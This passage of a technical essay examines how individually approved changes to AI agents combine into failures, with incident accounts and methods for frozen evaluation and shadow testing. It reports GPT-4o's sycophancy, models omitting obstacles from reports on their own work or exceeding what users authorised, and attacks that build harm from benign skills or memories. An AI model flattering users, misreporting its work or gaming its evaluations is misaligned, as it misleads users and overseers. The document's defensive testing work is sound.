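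The 18.2% is the share of warnings that were valid, and one pair can trigger several warnings. For example, two skills that together read files, use credentials and reach the network match three patterns. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 warnings. If the valid warnings are spread evenly across those pairs, about 8,600 pairs are really risky, or 4% of all the pairs tested. Given their estimate, Wang and colleagues put the maximum share at 6.8%.

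They then tested 13 of the pairs in an agent. Each pair could download, save and run a program, and all 13 included the same popular note-taking skill. They asked the agent directly to download, save and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and issued the command to run the file in 36. In a more tightly controlled set of nine trials per model, Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never tried to run the file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

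These results could suggest that the pairs made the agent dangerous, but a further experiment points the other way. With six models from other companies, the researchers kept the request the same and varied only the installed skills:

| Installed skills | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |

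The models complied most often when they had no skills. Compliance depended on the request and the model, at least for these six. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with Haiku.

The first four rows are the four versions from the interaction formula, and they give a large positive interaction, I = 11/18 − 12/18 − 11/18 + 17/18 = 5/18, or +28 points. Yet the agent with both skills was safer than the agent with neither. Each skill alone lowered compliance, and adding the first skill to the second lowered it no further. A positive interaction therefore does not establish a compositional failure, which also requires the smaller versions to be safe. Here the version with no skills was the least safe of all.

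### When someone chooses the combination

Two other studies do involve an attacker. Their rates measure what a person can achieve on purpose, so they should not be used to estimate how often ordinary changes fail by accident.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, started from 4,000 public skills and eight kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials or destroying files. They tested 70 pairs of skills for each kind. Nearly all the skills they selected had passed separate security scans. With unmodified skills and requests that described only a harmless task, 17.0% of the pairs chosen to suit the harm produced it, compared with 3.1% of pairs chosen at random. The rate for random pairs is closer to what might happen without an attacker, but it is based on only about 17 incidents in 560 pairs. A random pair of skills from a registry is also unlike two changes that one system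 wrote for its own work.

In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that attackers had an average success rate of 86% when they built up individually harmless experiences in an agent's memory. The rate rose as more of those experiences stayed in memory together. This matters most for systems that learn from conversations with the public, because any user can influence which changes such a system proposes.

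### From these rates to a deployed system

A rough estimate of the chance that a candidate will fail assumes that each pair of changes fails independently at these rates. Ten new changes form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. At 14% per pair, it would be above 99%.

Neither number means much, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured how a pair of changes behaves on one request, and the same pair can be harmless on the next. Failures also cluster. All of those on AgentDojo involved one tool, so a system may have many failures or none depending on whether it has that tool. The rates also apply only to eligible panels, whereas a real candidate can include changes that are unsafe alone and that review missed.

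A usable estimate would require the changes that a deployed system accepted over several months, the requests its users sent, and enough repeated runs to distinguish interactions between changes from chance. None of these studies had all three. Most also used models that are small or no longer among the strongest, and the differences between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus show how much results can depend on the model.

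The four-version design is useful for a narrower purpose, proving that separate approval does not guarantee safety. One convincing case is enough to prove this, and Zhang and colleagues found 43 with two changes and 18 with three. The design also identifies the changes responsible. A before-and-after comparison like the one by Shao and colleagues cannot do that, but it shows whether the whole system has become less safe on the cases tested. That is the first thing to find out when deciding whether to activate the changes, and it requires only two versions, the incumbent and the candidate.

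## Two product incidents: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, not AI systems, wrote, tested and released the changes in both incidents. But the approval path was the same as for a self-modifying system, and both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The incidents also involved large commercial models with real users, unlike most of the experiments.

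The difference in who writes the changes is shrinking. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in which Claude found slow parts of Anthropic's apps and wrote the fixes, while engineers approved every change. The team says none of the changes caused an incident for customers. Those changes concerned speed, which Claude could check by counting processor instructions. The changes to GPT-4o and Claude Code affected the quality of a model's answers, which is much harder to measure.

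### GPT-4o: the combined model passed its tests

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small adjustments to the training process independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model before launch.

The April 2025 candidate combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI treats this as a possible safety problem because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

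In the last stage of GPT-4o's training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One of OpenAI's changes to this stage added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this signal can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

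Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 10 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 6 points lower on each of two new signals. When the scores are added, the frank answer leads by 4 points with either new signal alone but trails by 2 with both. Because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, staff who tried each new signal separately would get a frank model both times, but combining the two would produce a flattering one.

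Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model on questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users, and had experts talk to the model. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The model generally did well on the questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

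None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

Sycophancy was a known risk that OpenAI could have thought to test for. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

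The good A/B test result was weak evidence that the model's answers were good, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and the new reward signal came from the same buttons. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval.

Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of measurements to check before release, and thinks it natural for researchers to trust those over a gut feeling. New models often seem odd, and it can be hard to work out what is wrong.

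Memory makes testing harder still. OpenAI saw stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. To test for this, as Lambert points out, OpenAI would need to invent users with different histories, and it could never cover every possible history. A test with empty memory would miss the problem, just as it would miss the refund agent's mistake.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday.

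It is less certain that this was a compositional failure. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It published no sycophancy results for versions with fewer changes. The separate tests don't settle the question, because a change can look beneficial on tests that don't measure sycophancy and still make the model more sycophantic. The thumbs-up signal alone might have caused most of the increase in sycophancy, or several changes might each have added a little. In its first statement, OpenAI gave a simpler cause, too much focus on short-term feedback, which would fit the thumbs-up signal being mainly responsible.

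Under any of these explanations, a good sycophancy test on the combined model should have revealed the problem before launch. If one change was responsible, running the same test on that change would have revealed it earlier. Testing the combined model did not help OpenAI because it measured the wrong things. Choosing what to measure is part of designing the evaluation set.

### Claude Code: separate faults and a possible interaction

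In March and April 2026, users complained that the quality of Claude Code's work had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three harness changes. The model's weights stayed the same, and the problem did not involve safety.

| Change | Active | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
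| Clear old reasoning when a user resumes a session after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| Limit the length of responses in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

Only the lower effort setting and the caching bug were active at the same time, for about 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the changes overlapping. Anthropic added the length limit six days after fixing the bug. The complaints were hard to tell apart because each change affected different users on a different schedule. For example, someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the bug.

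Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when the cause was three separate infrastructure bugs. Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of Claude Code, described by InfoQ, covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Like other before-and-after comparisons, the audit couldn't show which change was responsible.

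Anthropic knowingly made a poor trade-off with the effort setting. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed. The setting caused this harm on its own, not in combination with other changes. A better test might not have prevented it, because the tests did detect a loss and Anthropic misjudged how much loss to accept.

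The caching bug was also harmful on its own. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear that reasoning once, when a user returned to an old session. Instead, it cleared the reasoning repeatedly, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. A test of this change alone could have caught it, but only by leaving a session idle for over an hour and then continuing it for several turns.

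Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One tested message queuing on Anthropic's servers and applied only to staff. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic therefore missed the bug even when it tested public builds, and needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. This interaction is the opposite of a compositional failure, because an additional change hid an existing harm.

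A test must therefore run the version that users will receive, including the settings and experiments on the server as well as the app. OpenAI came to a similar view while investigating complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company moved all its staff to the setup its customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for particular users. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰ different versions of the product, or more than a billion billion. The Codex team attributed the complaints to "a combination of shifts in behavior" and several smaller faults. It was describing separate causes, and didn't show that any of them interacted.

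The length limit is the best candidate for a true interaction between changes at Anthropic. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it alongside the new Claude Opus 4.7. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see each one's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

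Anthropic says that the instruction did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", but the published figure doesn't prove this. Removing the line measures its effect with the rest of the prompt in place, or h(11) − h(01) in the earlier notation. Measuring the interaction also requires the line's effect without the other changes, h(10) − h(00), which Anthropic doesn't report. The earlier clean tests can't provide it because they used a narrower set of evaluations, which might have missed a loss from the length limit alone. Anthropic's diagnosis is plausible, but there is stronger evidence that broader evaluation was needed than that the changes interacted.

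Anthropic added the instruction because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One prompt change can therefore create several candidates, one for each model that will receive it. A pass with one model is little evidence that the others will pass.

It is also unclear how completely withdrawing the word limits restored the earlier prompt. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief afterwards. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the limits Anthropic withdrew, so they may have been other instructions that stayed in place. Removing one line from a prompt restores the earlier version only if nothing else has changed in the meantime, whereas OpenAI had restored an entire earlier model.

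### What the companies changed afterwards

Both companies announced changes to how they test and release new versions:

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process; improve the other evaluations and A/B tests; check more closely that models follow the Model Spec | Run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change; keep testing the effect of individual lines |
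| Approval | Let problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or personality block a launch, even when the numbers look good; give testers' impressions more weight | Make prompt changes easier to review and audit; give the automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code |
| Version tested | No specific change | Have more staff use the exact public build; restrict model-specific changes to the intended model |
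| Release | Sometimes offer an early version to volunteers first | For changes that might reduce intelligence, use a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout |
| Communication | Announce even small updates and list their known limitations | Explain product decisions on a dedicated account and on GitHub |

These measures address the failures each company found. Anthropic's rule that every prompt change must pass a broad set of evaluations would probably have exposed the problem with the length limit, since a broader set did expose it later. But the rule leaves open whether staff must test pending changes together. Neither list sets a numerical limit on how much worse a new version may be.

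OpenAI later cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, because of the model's behaviour, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better at finishing tasks, but less reliable in explaining what it had done and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. OpenAI still had to investigate the cause, so there is no basis for attributing these problems to combined changes.

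OpenAI's releases now visibly include comparisons with earlier versions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran attacks that had got past earlier safeguards to check that the new model resisted them. A comparison can also show that a new model is worse in some way without stopping its release. OpenAI released both of its November models after finding that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

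## Building the frozen evaluation set

OpenAI tested the combined GPT-4o model but missed its sycophancy because none of the tests it relied on measured sycophancy. A comparison between the candidate and the incumbent depends on which cases and graders are chosen, and on using the same ones for both versions.

### What to fix, and who may alter it

If the test changes along with the system, a better score may only mean that the test has become easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which this happened. Some systems kept scoring well on tests they had written themselves while their scores on sealed tests fell. Some graders became more lenient without any improvement in the systems they graded.

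Fixing the cases alone is not enough, because other parts of the test can move the score just as much:

| Part of the test | What to record | What could go wrong if it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The request, the contents of memory, the date and the right outcome | Someone drops a case that the candidate fails |
| Tool environment | The simulated tools, their starting data, and any limits on time or turns | The agent runs out of turns before the dangerous step |
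| Graders | Prompts, code and the exact model version | A newer grading model is more lenient |
| Scoring rules | What counts as a failure, and how results add up | A half-refusal counts as safe in one test and unsafe in the next |
| Repeats | The number of runs per case | The pass rate moves although the system has not |
| Incumbent's results | A full record of every run, as well as the scores | Nobody can rescore the baseline later |

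An incorrect turn limit can invalidate a test. For their airline tests, Tayebati and colleagues set the limit in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays stopped before the agent reached the behaviour being tested.

The number of repeats matters because agents vary from run to run. If a case counts as passed only when the agent behaves safely every time, an agent that is safe in 90% of runs passes 90% of the time with one run but 66% of the time with four. A team that went from one run to four would see what looked like a large regression in a system that had not changed.

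The system must not be able to read or alter the evaluation set or its graders. If it could read them, it could learn the answers without becoming safer. The set should have an owner who does not propose changes to the system, and any alteration to the set should require a written reason and a second person's approval. Pu and colleagues recommend recording who has the authority to modify each grader.

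A course page by Anthropic on testing coding agents shows one way to freeze the evaluation cases. The test program copies the cases before any run starts, removes them from the agent's working folder, and grades from the copy. But the cases are stored in the same repository as the agent's configuration, so a single proposal could alter both. For a self-modifying system, changes to the cases need separate approval.

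### Choosing the cases

Protected cases come from tasks that the incumbent already handles well, but one success should not be enough to qualify a task. If the incumbent succeeds at a task only half the time, an identical candidate will fail it half the time, and each failure will look like a regression. Running the incumbent several times on each possible case and protecting only those it handles every time avoids most of these false alarms.

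The source of the cases also matters. Tayebati and colleagues' harness saves a session for replay only after detecting a failure in it, so sessions that went well throughout never become protected cases. The researchers give this as one reason their check on the accumulated rules missed the decline described earlier, which was spread across all the agent's tasks. A better set would also sample ordinary successful work, including some long tasks, which suffered most from accumulated skills in the experiments by Shang and colleagues. The cases should also look like real requests, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

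Safety cases need a separate score for each type of harm. If ten of 400 cases test privacy, a candidate that fails all ten loses only 2.5 percentage points overall and would still pass under a three-point threshold. For the refund agent, the types of harm might be paying the wrong account, revealing a customer's details, and paying without a required approval. An organisation's own written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are a good source of these types. Pu and colleagues suggest writing "not evaluated" beside any requirement that nobody has tested, which lets whoever approves the candidate see the gaps.

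For each type of harm, the set also needs some harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. An agent that refuses every refund never pays the wrong account, so it would get a perfect score on a set without legitimate refunds.

Past incidents are another source of cases. Anthropic advises the team that owned an incident to write a permanent case for it. The case has to recreate both the request and the conditions, such as the idle session that triggered the Claude Code caching bug. If the system studied an incident to propose a change, passing that exact case is weak evidence for the change, so the set also needs variants the system has not seen. Shah and Kathrotia recommend strictly separating the tasks used to develop changes, accept them and report final results.

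### Why rare combinations need their own cases

A collection of ordinary tasks and past incidents can easily contain no example of a new dangerous combination. Suppose two changes cause harm together on a share q of the tasks a system receives, and the set has N tasks drawn at random from the same kind of work. Each task has a probability of 1 − q of not triggering the harm, so the chance that the whole set contains no example is

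(1 − q)^N.

| Number of cases (N) | q = 0.5% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 95% |
| 400 | 13% | 67% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0 | 5% |

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 real tasks. That is enough to notice that an agent has stopped doing its job, but the first row shows that it reveals little about rare harms. At q = 0.1%, a shop's agent handling 10,000 refund requests a month would make about ten harmful mistakes, yet a set of 400 cases would probably contain no example of one. A set needs about 3/q cases, or 3,000 here, to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

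These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test detects the harm whenever a case could trigger it. If the graders catch only 80% of harmful actions, the chance of missing the problem with 400 cases at q = 0.5% rises from 13% to 20%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but sixty variants of one refund request would not be.

Purpose-built cases solve the problem by raising q instead of N. The refund agent's mistake affects only returning customers whose stored account is out of date. Even if the candidate mishandled only 30% of these customers, the chance of ten such cases all passing would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten well-chosen cases can therefore be more likely to expose a mistake than thousands of random ones, provided someone knows which conditions to include.

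### Covering combinations systematically

Software engineers have a method for choosing these conditions, called combinatorial interaction testing. The tester lists the conditions that might matter, gives each one a few possible values, and looks for a small group of tests that contains every combination of two values, or of three or more. For a returning customer of the shop, four cases cover every pair:

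| Case | Stored account | Items in the order | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | One | Under $500 |
| 2 | Open | Several | Over $500 |
| 3 | Closed | One | Over $500 |
| 4 | Closed | Several | Under $500 |

Testing every combination would take eight cases. Case 3 would reveal a failure that requires a closed account and a large refund, but none of the four cases would reveal a failure that also requires several items.

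The saving grows with the number of conditions because one test covers many combinations at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions form 120 groups of three, and each group can take eight combinations of values, which makes 960 three-way combinations. A single test covers 120 of them, one from each group. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues, 2009) shows how 13 tests can cover all 960, whereas testing every combination of all ten conditions would take 1,024.

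They also report that, across ten commercial projects, testers who covered all pairs found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who picked cases by hand, and 13% more defects in total. One of the four writers had founded a company that sells tools for the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

How many conditions to combine depends on how many it takes to trigger a typical fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted them in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the percentage of failures that each number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger:

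| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | |

No failure took more than six conditions to trigger. Testing every pair of conditions would have triggered 93% of the NASA failures but only 70% of those in the web server.

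It is unclear how well this applies to AI agents. The studies could count only failures that someone had found and explained, and for medical devices, only 109 of 342 recalls had enough information to use. NIST notes that the failures left after testing may involve more conditions than the failures already removed. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events, which is common in an agent's long tasks.

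The method treats all inputs with the same values as equivalent, but a model may handle two wordings of the same request differently, so each combination needs several wordings. When a model fails because a prompt has too many instructions, the cause is their total number, which no combination of three or four conditions captures. The NASA figures are a good reason to cover pairs and triples first, but they don't show that six conditions are enough for an agent.

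NIST distinguishes between combining inputs and combining configuration settings. The frozen set combines inputs, because the candidate already has all of its changes active. Useful inputs to combine bring different parts of the harness into the same task, such as an old memory entry, a request that matches two skills, or a job that needs a new tool. Whoever writes the cases can look at the list of pending changes for ideas, but must finish writing before seeing how the candidate behaves. The incumbent must run on the same cases.

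An agent may not use both components even when both are available. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that check whether new code actually ran during a test, so that unused code cannot pass by chance. For the refund agent, the record of each run should show that the agent read the stored account. If it didn't, the run did not test the stored accounts, even if the agent passed.

A tester can also check the set by breaking the system on purpose. Pu and colleagues' method, TeSearch, looks for small groups of tests that can detect deliberate alterations to a program. On one coding agent, these tests rejected 59.9% of the alterations that affected its behaviour, while the project's own tests rejected 25.3%. The TeSearch tests also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the alterations that did not affect its behaviour. The shop could check its own set by turning on stored accounts and the no-confirmation instruction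 together in a test copy. If every case still passed, the set would need more work.

### When the grader is wrong

Code can check some outcomes exactly, such as which account received the money. For others, such as whether the agent explained a refusal honestly, the grader is often another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

Tayebati and colleagues found such a mistake while developing their AppWorld tests. Their grading models gave a written reason for each score, and in 14% of the reasons sampled, they blamed the agent for using the harness's own harmless, read-only tools. They also gave 31 undeserved scores of zero. The researchers left the harness unchanged and told the graders to treat the tools as neutral. In a new sample of 4,800 reasons, the graders mentioned the tools in 2,251 but blamed the agent for using them in only about eight (0.17% of the sample), and one undeserved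 zero remained.

Using the same grader for both versions does not remove this kind of error. The unmodified agent had no such tools, so the graders could penalize only the self-modifying one for having them. Similarly, a grader unfamiliar with the shop's order-lookup tool might mark down every candidate that has it, which would look exactly like a regression. Reading a sample of the grader's reasons is a good way to catch this, although the 0.17% covers only the error the researchers already knew about.

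A grader can also miss real harm. Anthropic gives an example in which an insurer's coding agent is instructed not to log the full contents of requests and responses. Someone shortens the instruction file by removing this instruction. Other safeguards already keep any field tagged as personal data out of the logs, so the change looks safe. In the test, the agent logs an entire response, including an untagged note with a customer's name and phone number. A script that searches the logs for tagged fields finds no problem. Only a separate check for any logged response catches it.

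The first script relied on the same tags as the remaining safeguards, so it would miss the same failures. A grader for a safety case should check the outcome itself wherever possible. Before freezing the set, its owner should also compare the graders with human judgments on known safe and known harmful runs, counting false alarms and missed harms separately.

### Keeping the set up to date

A frozen set becomes less representative as the system gains tools and its users bring new tasks. If the shop starts selling gift cards, none of the 400 cases in the set will involve one. The owner should then create a new version of the set with added cases and keep the old version.

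Scores from different versions of the evaluation set are not comparable. Suppose the incumbent passes 392 of the 400 cases (98%), and the owner adds 100 harder ones, of which it passes 80. Its score falls to 94.4% although the system is the same. The owner therefore needs to record the incumbent's results on the new version before testing a candidate on it. Comparisons over a longer period should use only the cases that both versions share.

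Sometimes the right answer to a case changes, for example when the shop starts to allow refunds it used to prohibit. Rewriting the case would make its new results incomparable with earlier ones, so it is better to leave the case out of the new version of the set and write another. Stored scores can also become outdated. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when safety rules tighten, scores recorded under the old rules can keep unsafe older versions of the system available unless someone tests those versions again.

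Anthropic notes that as models improve, some cases stop distinguishing good versions from bad ones, and teams need to add new cases. A protected case that every version has passed for a year is still worth keeping, because it is there to fail when a candidate breaks something, which may happen only once.

A grader may also have to change, perhaps because it has a fault or because a provider withdraws the model behind it. Pu and colleagues recommend scoring the same fixed candidates with both graders and comparing the results with a protected reference. Some invented scores show why:

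| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 96% | 98% |
| Candidate | 95% | 97% |

Comparing the candidate's new score, 97%, with the incumbent's recorded score, 96%, would show a gain of one point, but each grader shows a loss of one point when it scores both versions. If the owner has kept full records of the earlier runs, the new grader can score them without running either version again. The reference, such as human judgments that the system cannot influence, is needed because two graders can agree and both be wrong.

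Some researchers object to frozen evaluation altogether. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that assessing AI systems at release, as if they were finished products, ignores how their behaviour develops while they continue to learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar point about the usual sequence of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model, which depends heavily on the model staying frozen.

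Both criticisms concern evaluating a frozen system, whereas here only the test is frozen and every new candidate takes it. But a fixed set covers less and less of what the system currently does, and repeated use can lead to changes that fit its cases too closely. Dividing the set into two parts reduces much of this problem. The fixed core keeps the same cases to test whether the system can still handle what it used to handle. The refreshed part uses recent requests and tools to test whether the system is safe in its present work. The incumbent may also fail a refreshed case, so a candidate's failure counts as a regression only if the incumbent passes the same case. Neither part covers what an agent writes to its memory after the test, so an agent that learns every day needs more frequent testing than one that changes once a month.

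## Running the shadow test and finding the responsible combination

After freezing the evaluation set, the team can run the candidate and the incumbent on it. Most of the work is making sure the two versions differ only in the pending changes.

### The procedure

1. Pin the incumbent. Save an exact copy of everything that shapes its behaviour, including the model version, prompts, memory, skills, tools, control code and server settings.
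2. Assemble the candidate from a copy of the incumbent plus every pending change. If two changes rewrite the same sentence of a prompt, someone must decide on the merged wording, and the candidate must contain exactly that wording.
3. Run both versions on the same cases, with every outward action blocked or simulated. Restore the same memory and starting data before each run, or what the agent writes to memory in one case could affect the next.
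4. Repeat each case several times with both versions.
5. Compare the results for each type of harm and apply the threshold set in advance.
6. Record both versions, every run and the decision.

If another change becomes active before the candidate does, the team has to rebuild the candidate on the new incumbent and test it again.

Simulating an action is usually better than blocking it. If the refund agent tries to pay and gets an error, it may retry, apologise or hand over to staff, none of which it would do in normal use. A simulated bank accepts the payment, records the account number and returns the same response as the real bank, so a grader can see where the money would have gone. The test copy should also have no passwords for the real bank, in case someone forgets to replace a real tool with a simulated one.

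GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy in steps, describes two kinds of test. In staged mode, people see a preview of what the workflow would do. In the more realistic test, which GitHub calls shadow evaluation, the workflow writes to a disposable target instead of the live system. A preview is enough to judge the workflow's decisions, but writing to a disposable target also exposes faults in carrying them out, such as wrong permissions or duplicate actions. GitHub also advises saving the workflow's predictions when it makes them, because reconstructing them later from logs is unreliable.

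Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance. Suppose two equally safe versions each handle each of 100 cases correctly 90% of the time. With one run per case, the difference between their scores typically varies by about 4 percentage points, and with four runs per case by about 2. Alternating between the versions also helps, because a provider could alter a hosted model halfway through the test.

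### Why one version is enough

Each of n pending changes can be present or absent, so there are 2ⁿ possible versions of the system. Ten changes give 1,024 versions, and 20 give more than a million. Isolated review tests only the n versions that contain a single change, so if n is more than one, it never tests the version about to go live, which contains all of them.

The shadow test runs the combined version directly, so nobody has to guess which changes to test together. At least one test case must still exercise the relevant changes.

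In their study of compositional failures, Zhang and colleagues tested SHE, a published method that re-evaluates the whole harness. It stopped 31 of their 43 pair failures: 16 of 22 on AgentDojo, 1 of 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 14 of 19 on Agent Security Bench. It needed between 260 and 1,200 test runs per change, depending on the benchmark. HarnessLens, which tests only the behaviour that a change is likely to affect, needed between 114 and 320 runs and stopped 29 failures, but the agent completed fewer of its tasks. In this study, whole-version testing with SHE was a large improvement on isolated review, which by definition would have missed all 43 failures, but SHE still missed more than a quarter of them.

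A pass applies only to the version tested. If a fourth change had restored the refund agent's confirmation question, the candidate would have been safe, but removing that change later would have left A and B active without the question.

### Merge queues in software

Companies where many programmers edit the same code have long had to deal with changes that work separately but not together. A merge queue catches these conflicts by testing each change on top of the current code plus the changes ahead of it in the queue.

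*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes SubmitQueue, Uber's merge queue, and measures how often changes conflict. It counts a conflict as real when the earlier changes work together and the newest change works alone, but all of them together break the code. In nine months of data from Uber's iPhone and Android apps, two pending changes to the same parts of the code had a 5% chance of a real conflict, and 16 such changes had a 40% chance. If the newest change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other 15, the figure would be 54%, so the conflicts seem to cluster somewhat.

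Before Uber launched one new version of its rider app, programmers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its own tests, but together they made the app perform substantially worse, and engineers spent several hours finding the few responsible. In one week before Uber introduced the queue, its iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time, but afterward it always passed.

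Uber's data also support the rule about rebuilding and retesting. When programmers submitted changes based on code that was one to ten hours out of date, those changes had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the current code.

The main drawback of a queue is delay. With 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, a queue that tested them one at a time would keep the last change waiting for over 20 days. SubmitQueue therefore starts tests before earlier ones finish. It may test the second change both on top of the first, in case the first passes, and without it, in case the first fails. For n changes there are 2ⁿ − 1 such tests, but the queue needs only n of them, so it uses a statistical model to predict which ones it will need.

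Wrong predictions waste computing time. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SubmitQueue abandoned 40% to 65% of its test builds before they finished. Better scheduling later cut its use of testing resources by about 53%. GitHub's and GitLab's merge queues always predict that every earlier change will pass, so when one fails, they must retest the changes behind it.

Uber's conflict rates can't be used as estimates for AI agents, because the changes and tests are very different. Uber can also use the structure of its code to work out which changes cannot affect each other, and test those separately. Nobody has a comparable method for agents, where one sentence in a prompt may affect any action, so it is safer to assume that any two changes could interact.

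A queue is also a poor way to explain a failure. With the refund agent, the queue would accept whichever of changes A and B came first and reject the other because the two fail together. This would keep the harmful combination out, but someone reading only the result would blame the rejected change alone.

### Finding the cause in the refund example

Suppose the shop's frozen set includes 20 cases in which a returning customer has changed banks. The incumbent handles all 20 correctly. The candidate, with changes A (stored payout accounts), B (no confirmation question) and C (the order-lookup tool), sends the money to the old account in 14 of them. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the shop keeps the incumbent and looks for the cause.

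It first tests the three pairs on the same 20 cases. Only A and B fail together, so the shop then tests each of those two alone:

| Changes active | Cases failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None (the incumbent) | 0 |
| A, B and C (the candidate) | 14 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |

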